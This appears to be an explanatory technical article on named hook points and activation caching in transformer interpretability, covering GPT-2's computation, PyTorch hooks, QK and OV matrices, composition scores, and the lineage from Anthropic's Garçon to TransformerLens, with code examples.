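# Named hook points and activation caching in transformer interpretability

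## Background: what a transformer computes and how PyTorch lets a researcher read it

A hook point is a named place inside a transformer where a researcher can read or replace the numbers the model is computing. An activation cache stores those numbers from one run. Researchers use both in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into steps that people can follow. The names in common use go back to internal tools that Anthropic built in 2021. They spread through two open-source libraries, EasyTransformer and then TransformerLens, and by 2026 researchers could attach similar names to existing model code without rewriting it.

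A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a score for every token that might come next. Interpretability researchers usually study GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most load it through Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. The defaults in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation match this model: 12 layers (also called blocks), 12 attention heads per layer, a width of 768, room for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each head therefore works with vectors of 768 / 12 = 64 numbers, and each layer's MLP, a small two-step network, has 4 × 768 = 3,072 neurons.

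### One prompt through one block

GPT-2's tokenizer turns the prompt "Hello world" into two tokens, numbers 15496 and 995. Everything the model computes from them is a tensor, an array of numbers whose shape lists the length of each axis. The steps below follow Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* from release 3.2.0 of the library, an old version that sets out the whole calculation in plain Python.

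The model first looks up each token in a table of 50,257 rows and each position in a table of 1,024 rows, where every row holds 768 numbers. It then adds the two rows for each position, which gives a tensor of shape [1, 2, 768] for one prompt, two positions and 768 numbers per position. This is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

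The first block begins by normalizing a copy of the stream, leaving the original unchanged. For each position, layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

One matrix multiplication then turns each normalized vector into 2,304 numbers, which the code cuts into a query, a key and a value of 768 numbers each, and then into 12 heads of 64. Queries, keys and values therefore each hold 12 × 2 × 64 numbers, with shape [1, 12, 2, 64]. (The code flips the last two axes of the keys, ready for the next multiplication. TransformerLens puts position before head, so the same tensor has shape [1, 2, 12, 64] there.)

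Within each head, the query at position i meets the key at position j in a dot product:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64

The scores have shape [1, 12, 2, 2], a two-by-two grid for each head. GPT-2 predicts the next token from earlier ones, so the code overwrites the scores of all later positions with −10,000. A softmax then exponentiates each row and divides by the row's sum, so the weights in each row add up to one and the overwritten entries become zero. The result is the attention pattern A, which has the same shape. The row for "Hello" is always (1, 0) because nothing comes before it. The row for "world" depends on the scores. If they were 1 for "Hello" and 3 for "world", the weights would be about 0.12 and 0.88.

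Each head uses these weights to average its value vectors:

zᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) vⱼ

In every head of every layer, z at "Hello" is that token's own value vector. At "world", with the weights above, z would be 0.12 of one value vector plus 0.88 of the other. The tensor z has shape [1, 12, 2, 64].

The code next joins the 12 heads' z vectors into one vector of 768 numbers per position and multiplies it by a single 768 × 768 output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own 64 × 768 slice of the matrix and adding up the 12 products. Each product is a head result, the vector that one head adds to the residual stream. Stored separately, the head results would form a tensor of shape [1, 2, 12, 768], but the ordinary code never computes it because one large multiplication is faster. A learned bias, which belongs to no single head, is then added to complete the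 attention layer's output. Elhage and colleagues use the similar term "result vector" for z, before multiplication by the output matrix, whereas "head result" in later usage means the vector after it. They also combine the query and key weights into one product, the QK matrix, and the value and output weights into another, the OV matrix.

The block adds the attention output, of shape [1, 2, 768], to the residual stream. It then normalizes a copy of the updated stream and passes it to the MLP. One matrix expands each position from 768 numbers to 3,072, a smooth nonlinear function called GELU acts on each number separately, and a second matrix brings the result back to 768. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention lets the computation at "world" use information from "Hello". The block then adds the MLP's output to the stream and passes the stream to the next block.

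After 12 blocks, the model normalizes the stream one last time and compares each position's vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives scores, called logits, with shape [1, 2, 50257].

### Weights, activations and two kinds of cache

The matrices, biases, scales and shifts described here are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Each block of GPT-2 small has about 7.1 million weights, the 12 blocks together have about 85 million, and the embedding tables bring the model's total to roughly 124 million. Everything else (queries, scores, patterns, z, the residual stream) is an activation, which the model computes from a particular text. According to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, activations represent features, which are properties of the input, and weights compute later features from earlier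 ones.

Activations also change size with the input. For "Hello world", one layer's attention pattern has 48 numbers. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a 33-token sentence yields a pattern of shape [12, 33, 33], or 13,068 numbers, because the number of entries grows with the square of the input's length in tokens.

Anyone can inspect a model's weights by opening the weights file. Activations are harder to inspect because the program normally discards each one as soon as the next step has used it. An activation cache is a dictionary from names to tensors that saves activations during one run so that a person can examine them afterwards.

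The word "cache" has a second and more common meaning in work on transformers. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The causal mask guarantees that those earlier keys and values never change, so the program can store them instead of recomputing them. Hugging Face's *Caching* guide describes this key-value cache, which holds one tensor of keys and one of values for every layer, each of shape [batch, heads, positions, head width]. After "Hello world" it would hold 3,072 numbers per layer, but no queries, attention patterns, MLP activations or residual stream. The model uses the key-value cache on the next step, while an activation cache plays no part in the computation unless a researcher copies something back from it. GPT-2's `use_cache` setting, on by default, controls only the key-value cache. TransformerLens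 also has a separate class for keys and values, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.past_key_value_caching* page describes as a store for generating text.

When a model generates text with a key-value cache, each step after the first feeds only the newest token through the network. A researcher who records the residual stream during generation therefore gets a tensor one position long from each of those steps, and has to join these to the first step's tensor to cover the whole text.

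### What an ordinary PyTorch hook can reach

PyTorch, the software framework in which most of these models run, already has a way to intercept activations. It builds a network out of modules. According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a module packages weights with a `forward` function that uses them, and modules can contain other modules. Each GPT-2 block is a module that contains an attention module, an MLP module and two LayerNorms. The attention module contains the matrix that makes queries, keys and values and the matrix that produces the output.

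A forward hook attaches a hook function, written by the user, to one of these modules. The mechanism depends on a small indirection, which the developer note *PyTorch hooks Part 2* sets out: a program evaluates a module by calling the module object and not its `forward` function directly, and that outer call runs any attached hooks around the calculation. The hook function receives three things, namely the module, its inputs and its output. If it returns a new value, that value replaces the output for the rest of the run. If it returns nothing, the run goes on unchanged. Saving the output of the first block's MLP takes a few lines:

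```python
saved = {}

def save_output(module, inputs, output):
    saved["mlp"] = output

handle = model.transformer.h[0].mlp.register_forward_hook(save_output)
model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

After this runs on "Hello world", `saved["mlp"]` holds a tensor of shape [1, 2, 768]. PyTorch calls a hook when a module starts or finishes, so a researcher can read an activation this way only if it is an input or output of some module. By default, the hook also doesn't receive inputs passed by keyword, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* reference page.

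For the old GPT-2 code, these rules have uneven consequences:

| Activation | Shape for "Hello world" | Where a forward hook finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | [1, 2, 768] | Input of the block |
| Queries, keys, values | [1, 12, 2, 64] each | Output of `attn.c_attn`, joined as [1, 2, 2304] |
| Attention scores | [1, 12, 2, 2] | Nowhere |
| Attention pattern | [1, 12, 2, 2] | Input of `attn.attn_dropout` |
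| z | [1, 12, 2, 64] | Input of `attn.c_proj`, joined as [1, 2, 768] |
| Head results | [1, 2, 12, 768] | Nowhere: the code never computes them |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | [1, 2, 768] | Input of `ln_2` |
| MLP neurons after GELU | [1, 2, 3072] | Input of `mlp.c_proj` |
| Residual stream leaving the block | [1, 2, 768] | First item of the block's output |

Hooks can't read the attention scores because the code computes them in an ordinary function, `_attn`, and no module takes them as input or returns them as output. The same function computes the attention pattern, but a researcher can read the pattern by hooking dropout, the module it happens to pass through next. Dropout randomly zeroes numbers during training and does nothing afterwards. The researcher can also set the model to return its attention weights as an extra output.

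Newer code is less likely to expose the attention pattern to a hook. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* guide explains that the library now passes the whole attention calculation to an interchangeable function, which need not return the pattern. The basic version builds the full pattern in memory. Faster versions such as FlashAttention-2 work through it in small blocks, so the complete pattern may never exist as a single tensor, in which case no hook can save it. Dumas's (2025) *nnterp*, a library for reading many models through one interface, therefore has to use the slower basic version and read variables in the middle of the calculation to offer attention patterns at all.

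Another drawback of forward hooks is that they stay attached until the program removes them. In a small PyTorch example, one entry in a module's output is −0.5059. It becomes −0.5752 when a hook adds 1 to every input, and −1.0980 when a second hook also alters the output. It returns to −0.5059 only after both hooks are removed. In an interactive session, where a researcher runs many experiments on one loaded model, a forgotten hook keeps changing every later result without raising an error. For example, the TransformerLens notebook uses a hook to set one first-layer head's value vectors to zero, which raises the model's loss (its average prediction error) on the 33-token sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. If that hook had stayed on, the next run, meant to be unmodified, would have started from 5.453. TransformerLens automatically removes temporary hooks at the end of a run, but according to the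 notebook, a crash inside a hook can prevent this.

### The same part under different names

To attach a hook, a researcher has to know the module's name, which depends on who wrote the model. Dumas gives the example of the list of blocks, which is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Meta's LLaMA. The two lists serve the same purpose, but the code above, which saves an MLP output from GPT-2, would stop with an error on LLaMA before the model computed anything. An experiment that compares ten families of models may need ten sets of names, and a mistake in any of them can lead the researcher to read the wrong tensor.

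Some earlier tools already offered a common interface to different networks. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) is an open-source library that extracts activations from both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Its `Extractor` class runs a model over a body of text and can write intermediate activations to disk as it goes, which helps researchers whose machines have little memory. `ActivationReader` then fetches the activations for chosen sentences. The library was mainly meant for linguistic research. For instance, researchers could train a small classifier on the saved activations to test whether they contained information such as a noun's grammatical number.

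## QK and OV matrices, 2021 to 2022: from equations to a class for low-rank products

A hook can read a head's value vectors and its z, but the individual numbers in them have no fixed meaning. Doubling a head's value weights and value biases while halving its output weights doubles every number in the value vectors and z, but doesn't change the head result or anything the model computes afterwards. The head's effect depends on the product of the two weight matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. The same is true of the query and key weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore built their 2021 analysis on two products per head: the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, which determines what it copies or writes.

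"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and describes leaving out MLPs as a very substantive change. Its equations also omit biases and LayerNorm, which it treats as more superficial changes. Biases can be restored by adding a coordinate to the residual stream that always equals 1, so that each bias becomes an ordinary weight on that coordinate. LayerNorm is harder to restore. Its fixed parts can merge into neighbouring weights, but it also divides each position's vector by a standard deviation that varies with the input. The trained models did use LayerNorm, so the equations describe them only up to that changing scale.

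### From joined heads to two matrices

The paper writes each activation as a column of numbers and multiplies it by weights on the left. With xⱼ for the residual stream at position j, a head's value vector is vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, where W_V has 64 rows and 768 columns. In this notation, the single multiplication of the 12 joined z vectors by the output matrix splits into one term per head, each with its own block of 64 columns:

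[W_O¹ W_O² … W_O¹²] · [z¹; z²; …; z¹²] = W_O¹z¹ + W_O²z² + … + W_O¹²z¹²

This works because each column of the output matrix multiplies exactly one number in the stack, and the first 64 of those numbers come from the first head. No head's term contains anything from another head in the same layer, so a researcher can study each head's term separately.

Now take a single head and write out its z:

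head result at i = W_O Σⱼ A(i, j) W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ A(i, j) (W_O W_V) xⱼ

W_O can move inside the sum because it is the same at every position and A(i, j) is just a number. The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix, with 768 rows and 768 columns. The attention score works out in a similar way (leaving aside the division by √64):

qᵢ · kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

Here W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK matrix. Queries, keys and values have dropped out of both formulas.

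The QK matrix is used to compute the attention pattern, which mixes positions and applies the same weights to all 768 coordinates. The OV matrix then mixes the coordinates, in the same way at every position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a simplified model once to save its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

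In a one-layer model, both matrices can be extended to the vocabulary. Let W_E be the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix that turns the stream into logits. Each entry of W_U W_O W_V W_E is the amount by which full attention to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. Each entry of W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E is the attention score from a current token to a possible source token. Together, the two products describe the paper's "skip-trigrams", patterns of the form "source … current token, next token".

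This structure explains some odd errors. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither matrix links all three words. Elhage and colleagues found such errors by looking for large entries in the multiplied-out weights, without running the model on any text.

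### The order of multiplication in code

These formulas appear in the opposite order in TransformerLens' code. *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), a listing of the library's attention code, includes a comment explaining the difference. The paper multiplies by weights on the left, treating activations as columns, while TransformerLens multiplies by weights on the right, treating activations as rows.

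| | Elhage and colleagues | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | W_V x | x W_V |
| Shape of one head's W_V | 64 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| OV matrix | W_O W_V | W_V W_O |
| QK matrix | W_Qᵀ W_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
| Token-to-token OV matrix | W_U W_O W_V W_E | W_E W_V W_O W_U |

Each weight matrix in the right-hand column is the transpose of its namesake on the left. The library's OV matrix is therefore the transpose of the paper's. The QK matrix is the same in both, because both formulas put the query weights on the side of the attending position. Transposing a matrix leaves its eigenvalues, singular values and norm unchanged, so summary scores agree across the two conventions. Individual entries change position, so the effects of attending to the token " Paris" fill a column of the paper's token-to-token matrix but a row of the library's.

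A researcher who copies the paper's formula and types `W_O @ W_V` for one head in TransformerLens gets the wrong matrix without an error. The shapes are 64 × 768 and 768 × 64, so PyTorch can multiply them, but the result is a 64 × 64 matrix, not the OV matrix.

### How FactoredMatrix avoids the large product

An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 entries but a rank of at most 64. In other words, the head can read from at most 64 independent directions in the stream and write to at most 64. Multiplying out the two thin factors adds no information and takes more space, modestly for one OV matrix and enormously for its token-to-token version:

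| Matrix in GPT-2 small | Multiplied out | Kept as two factors |
|---|---|---|
| OV, one head | 589,824 entries (2.4 MB) | 98,304 entries (0.4 MB) |
| Token-to-token OV, one head | 2.53 billion entries (10.1 GB) | 6.43 million entries (26 MB) |
| Token-to-token OV, all 144 heads | 364 billion entries (1.45 TB) | 926 million entries (3.7 GB) |

These figures assume 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues recommend finding the narrowest point in any chain of matrix products and storing the matrix as two factors split there. TransformerLens does this with its `FactoredMatrix` class, whose code appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025).

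The class stores a left factor A and a right factor B and checks that their inner dimensions match. It multiplies them only when the user asks for the full product, `AB`. For the OV matrix, A is W_V and B is W_O. `model.OV` stacks these factors for every head in the model, with shapes [12, 12, 768, 64] and [12, 12, 64, 768].

When the user multiplies a factored matrix by another matrix on the right, the class compares its own outer and inner widths. If the outer width is larger (768 against 64, say), the class multiplies the new matrix into B and leaves A alone. Otherwise it multiplies A and B together and keeps the new matrix as the right factor. Multiplication on the left follows the same rule in mirror image. The token-to-token matrices for all heads then take one line:

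```python
full_OV = model.embed.W_E @ model.OV @ model.unembed.W_U
full_OV.eigenvalues   # shape [12, 12, 64]
```

Multiplying the 50,257 × 768 embedding by W_V gives a 50,257 × 64 matrix, and multiplying W_O by the unembedding gives a 64 × 50,257 matrix, so the inner width stays at 64. Multiplying the OV matrices of two heads also gives a factored matrix with an inner width of 64.

A singular value decomposition describes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch. The class first decomposes the two thin factors, A = U_a S_a V_aᵀ and B = U_b S_b V_bᵀ. It then decomposes the 64 × 64 matrix in the middle of the product AB, S_a V_aᵀ U_b S_b. This matrix has the same nonzero singular values as AB, and combining its rotations with U_a and V_b gives the decomposition of AB. For a 768 × 768 OV matrix, the class returns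 64 singular values and omits the other 704, which are all zero.

The singular values also give the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In an example from the TransformerLens notebook, a 5 × 5 product with an inner width of 2 has singular values 8.3126 and 5.3963, and both formulas give a norm of 9.9105.

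Eigenvalues allow a bigger shortcut. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Suppose v is an eigenvector of the reversed product BA, with eigenvalue k. Then

AB(Av) = A(BAv) = A(kv) = k(Av)

so Av is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue. For any k other than zero the argument also runs the other way, which means that AB and BA share all their nonzero eigenvalues. For a token-to-token matrix, AB is 50,257 × 50,257 and BA is 64 × 64. The work of finding eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's side, so the shortcut reduces it by a factor of several hundred million. The notebook gets the eigenvalues for all 144 heads in a few seconds.

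This shortcut doesn't work for norms. If A is the column (1, 2) and B is the row (3, −1), then AB has rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), and BA is the single number 1. The eigenvalues of AB are 1 and 0, as expected. But the norm of AB is √50, or about 7.07, while the norm of BA is 1.

Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in their own library for low-rank matrices, which reversed products when it computed Frobenius norms. The error affected one diagram, which showed how strongly heads in a two-layer model fed into one another. The corrected diagram kept the main link but showed that two second-layer heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. TransformerLens avoids the problem by calculating the norm from the singular values.

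### A score for copying

Copying is the simplest thing an OV matrix can do: attention to a token makes that token more likely to come next. If a token-to-token OV matrix has a positive real eigenvalue, there is some combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Elhage and colleagues used the signs of the eigenvalues to detect copying, and the TransformerLens notebook turns them into one number per head:

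copying score = Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. Eigenvalues of 2, 1 and −1 would give 2 / 4 = 0.5. Complex eigenvalues, which arise when a matrix rotates vectors, come in pairs. Their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still add to the denominator, so rotation pulls the score towards zero. A random matrix also scores near zero because its eigenvalues are about as often negative as positive. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the paper's one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with inspection of their largest entries.

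A high score is good evidence of copying but not proof. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, and therefore a perfect copying score, yet attention to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors of these matrices need not be at right angles. The paper acknowledges the possibility and describes matrices with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average". The description is accurate because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which are the effects of tokens on their own logits, so if the eigenvalues are positive, the average effect is too.

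The result also depends on which matrix the researcher chooses. The notebook scores every head in GPT-2 small twice, once with the 768 × 768 OV matrix and once with the token-to-token version. The two sets of scores correlate strongly, but some heads fall far from the trend, and Nanda does not explain why.

### Scores for composition

In a model with several layers, a later head can read what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. It can do so through its queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues define a score for each route. With OV₁ for the earlier head, QK₂ and OV₂ for the later one, and ‖M‖ for the Frobenius norm of M, the scores in the paper's convention are:

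- Query composition: ‖QK₂ᵀ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)
- Key composition: ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)
- Value composition: ‖OV₂ OV₁‖ / (‖OV₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

In a residual stream with two coordinates, a value composition score of 0.6 looks high but is slightly below chance. For example, suppose the earlier head writes only to the first coordinate, and its OV matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The later head's OV matrix has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), so it reads along a direction partly aligned with the first coordinate. The product of the two matrices has a single nonzero entry, 0.6, and both matrices have norm 1, so the heads' value composition score is 0.6. If the later head read along a random direction, the average score would be 2/π, or about 0.64.

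Chance scores are much lower in GPT-2 small. If the matrices of two heads point in random directions among the stream's 768 dimensions, the squared score averages 1/768, so a typical score is about 0.036. If the later head reads from exactly the 64 directions that the earlier head writes to, with equal strength in each, the score is 1/√64 = 0.125. A raw score of 0.1 therefore indicates a strong link, though it would be far below chance in the two-coordinate example. The paper subtracts the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. The `all_composition_scores` method in TransformerLens returns raw scores for every pair of heads, so users must make the correction themselves.

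In the paper's two-layer model, key composition stood out, which led to the discovery of induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and predicts that token again. For example, after "Michael Jordan", a second "Michael" makes the head attend to "Jordan". To do this, the head needs a key at "Jordan" that contains information about "Michael". A first-layer head supplies this by copying information from each token to the next position, and the induction head builds its keys from the result. Consistent with this explanation, both the token-matching term that runs through the earlier head and the OV matrix had strongly positive eigenvalues for the induction heads. A high composition score doesn't guarantee this, so the eigenvalues were a real test of the explanation.

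The scores are less reliable in larger models. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few large singular values can dominate them. For example, suppose an earlier head writes to one direction with strength 10 and to another with strength 1, and a later head reads equally from two directions, only one of which the earlier head writes to. The score is 0.70 if the shared direction is the strong one and 0.07 if it is the weak one. The scores also change substantially when TransformerLens simplifies the weights on loading, for instance by LayerNorm folding, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Two researchers who chose different loading options could therefore rank the same heads differently.

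Yamagiwa and colleagues propose the projection kernel, which measures only how much two sets of directions overlap, regardless of their strength. It ranges from 0 to 64 for heads of width 64 and equals 1 in both versions of the example above. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the ones researchers look at, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

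The highest-ranked pairs under the new measure more often join heads with known roles in one well-studied task, in which the model completes a sentence about two people by naming the one who receives something from the other. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle which measure is better, because a pair of heads with no role in that task may work together on other text. The projection kernel also gives equal weight to a head's strongest direction and to one it barely uses.

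### What the weights leave out

The QK matrix gives scores, but a head moves information according to the attention weights, which the softmax computes from all the scores in a row. In the "Hello world" example, a score of 3 gave a weight of 0.88 because the only other score was 1. Against a score of 5, it would give 0.12. Adding the same amount to every score in a row does not change the weights. A large entry in a token-to-token QK matrix therefore favors a source token only relative to other possible sources. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to compare entries for different query tokens.

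GPT-2 adds a bias to each query, and the dot product of this bias with the keys gives some source tokens higher attention scores regardless of the current token. `model.QK` omits this term because it contains only the product of the query and key weight matrices.

LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation also remains after folding. The divisor depends on the whole residual stream at a position, so the same head output can have a large effect in one sentence and a smaller one in another. Paths through different layers have different divisors, which makes the sizes of their effects hard to compare from weights alone.

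MLPs are a bigger problem. A composition score between a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9 covers only the direct path through the residual stream. Six MLPs lie between those heads, and each can transform the first head's output through GELU and write something new, or cancel what was there, which no fixed matrix product can represent. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that less than the remaining third can be analyzed without them because so many heads interact with MLPs. The token-to-token matrices are limited in a related way, since for a head in GPT-2's last layer they give only the effect of a raw embedding that the 11 earlier layers have left unchanged.

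GPT-2's position vectors are part of the residual stream, so a researcher can pass them through the same QK matrix as the tokens. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to position. The rotations partly cancel in the dot product, leaving a rotation R that depends only on the distance between positions i and j. In the code's convention, the fixed matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ becomes W_Q R(i − j) W_Kᵀ. If a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the rotation is one radian per position, their score is 1 at distance zero and −0.99 at distance three. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, notes that rotary scores contain positional information that isn't in the residual stream. In TransformerLens, `QK` contains no rotation, so for these models it describes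 only a token's attention to itself.

Even in their small models, Elhage and colleagues needed activations to check conclusions drawn from weights. Value composition had looked negligible for each pair of heads, but many small effects might have added up. To test this, they first ran the model and saved every attention pattern. They ran it again with those patterns fixed, saved each head's output, and added zeros to the stream in its place, so that only the direct path from embedding to logits remained. In the next run they added the outputs saved from the previous run, which restored the effect of heads acting alone, and a further run restored pairs. The drop in loss from each run to the next measured what that kind of path contributed, and the pairs contributed little. Each run had to save or replace activations at every head, and an internal Anthropic tool called Garçon let them do this.

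## From Garçon's probe points to TransformerLens's hook points, 2021 to 2022

Anthropic built Garçon because attaching PyTorch hooks in a notebook stops working once a model is too large for one computer. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the tool, was published on December 22, 2021, alongside "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". A researcher starts a server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model. The server runs one process on each GPU, and the researcher sends it requests from a notebook.

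Garçon gives the researcher a set of probe points, which are named places where a function can read or change a tensor. For example, `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` holds the MLP neurons of layer 4 after the nonlinear function. A probe function receives a "save context", where it can store data, and the tensor at that point. As with PyTorch hooks, the function can return a replacement or leave the original alone by returning `None`. Reading an activation looks like this:

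```python
def save_tensor(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.tensor = tensor

point = rmodel.probe_points['layers.4.mlp.post_activation']
rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(save_tensor)])
rmodel.recordings()
```

The last line returns a dictionary keyed by probe point name. It resembles an activation cache but holds only what the researcher asked to save. In a second example, the probe function sets one neuron to zero at `layers.4.mlp.pre_activation` and returns the changed tensor. This also makes the neuron's output zero if the activation function maps zero to zero, as GELU does.

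Weights follow a similar naming scheme. `get_parameter('layers.4.mlp.up_proj')` fetches the matrix that expands the residual stream to the width of the MLP, so a researcher can go from an activation to the weights that produce it by changing the end of the name.

Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, and Anthropic used it for essentially all its interpretability work. But the code depended heavily on the company's own models and infrastructure, so Elhage and colleagues shared the design and invited other labs to contact them about building something similar.

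### Nanda's open-source version

Neel Nanda, the second author of the Garçon document, left Anthropic to do independent research. In a note on the TransformerLens project page, Nanda describes being extremely frustrated by the available open-source tools. Many helped people train or use models, but very few helped them work out what a model was doing inside. In response, Nanda created EasyTransformer in 2022, which was soon renamed TransformerLens. According to an early TransformerLens notebook, the library has had breaking changes since the rename, and people with older code should install version 1. Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, the code for a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two people's names, still uses the old name.

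Nanda credits Garçon with inspiring the library's core features. The main demo notebook of TransformerLens identifies one specific debt: PyTorch hooks act on layers, whereas hook points act on activations, an idea that Nanda took from Garçon's probe points. The names themselves are similar but not identical:

| | Garçon | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons before the nonlinear function | `layers.4.mlp.pre_activation` | `blocks.4.mlp.hook_pre` |
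| MLP neurons after it | `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` | `blocks.4.mlp.hook_post` |
| First MLP weight matrix | `layers.4.mlp.up_proj` | `blocks.4.mlp.W_in` |
| What the user's function receives | Save context, tensor | Tensor, hook point |
| Where the model runs | On a server, across many GPUs if necessary | In the user's own program |

The last row reflects a difference in purpose. Garçon was meant for any model Anthropic might train, while Nanda wanted people outside large companies to be able to study small models in a free online notebook. According to the demo notebook, TransformerLens can't yet split a model across several GPUs, as models above roughly 7 billion parameters tend to require.

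Unseal, another open-source library, shows why it was useful to hook activations rather than layers. Its hooks attach to layers, so they can't separate the heads inside an attention layer. To save each head's contribution to the logits, Unseal has to wrap the attention layer's `_attn` function, the same function that hides GPT-2's attention scores from ordinary PyTorch hooks.

### How a hook point works

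A PyTorch hook can reach a tensor only if some module takes it in or returns it. TransformerLens therefore adds a small module at every activation that a researcher might want. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, this module, called `HookPoint`, is an identity: it returns whatever it receives. Three lines from the attention code, with some checks between them left out, show how the library uses it:

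```python
attn_scores = self.hook_attn_scores(attn_scores)
pattern = F.softmax(attn_scores, dim=-1)
pattern = self.hook_pattern(pattern)
```

The first and third lines normally change nothing. If a researcher attaches a hook function to `hook_pattern`, PyTorch runs the function on the module's output. The tensor the function returns becomes `pattern`, which the next step uses to average the value vectors.

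A hook point's name is its path through the model. For example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` refers to the object `model.blocks[5].attn.hook_z`, which is in the sixth block because counting starts at zero. The names of the query and key hook points include `attn` because they are inside the block's attention module, while the residual stream's hook points belong directly to the block and leave it out. The `setup` method gives each module its name and builds `hook_dict`, a dictionary from names to hook points.

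The drawback is that someone has to write a version of the model with these extra modules. TransformerLens has its own transformer code, `HookedTransformer`, and loads published weights into it. It also splits GPT-2's combined query, key and value matrix into three and gives the heads their own axis, so a researcher can select one head by number.

TransformerLens uses the same code for many families of models, which can make the code difficult to read, according to its *Getting Started* page. But an experiment written for one model often runs on another once the model name is changed. The demo notebook reruns an experiment this way on DistilGPT-2, a version of GPT-2 with half as many layers.

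### Reading and replacing an activation

A hook function takes the tensor and the hook point. For example, the demo notebook reads attention patterns to look for induction heads. It makes ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once, so that an induction head in the second half should attend 49 positions back. The following code is a slightly shortened version of the test:

```python
scores = torch.zeros(12, 12)

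def read_pattern(pattern, hook):
    stripe = pattern.diagonal(dim1=-2, dim2=-1, offset=-49)
    scores[hook.layer()] = stripe.mean(dim=(0, 2))

model.run_with_hooks(
    repeated_tokens,
    return_type=None,
    fwd_hooks=[(lambda name: name.endswith("pattern"), read_pattern)],
)
```

The function runs once in each layer and stores an average attention weight for each of that layer's 12 heads. It returns nothing, so it doesn't change the model's calculation. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014. Head 5 in layer 5 has an extremely high score, and a plot of its attention pattern on a shorter repeated sequence shows the expected stripe.

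To replace an activation, the function returns a tensor of the same shape. This example removes one head's contribution:

```python
def zero_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

edits = [("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", zero_head)]
new_logits = model.run_with_hooks("Hello world", fwd_hooks=edits)
```

The third axis of z indexes the heads, so the function zeroes head 3's z for every prompt and position, and the head adds nothing to the residual stream. Because the function edits the tensor in place, the change would take effect even without the `return` line. A function meant only to read an activation must therefore not edit it.

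Zeroing the head's value vectors at every position would have the same effect, because z is an average of them. At a single position, however, changing z affects only the head's output at that position, while changing a value vector also affects the output at every later position that attends to it.

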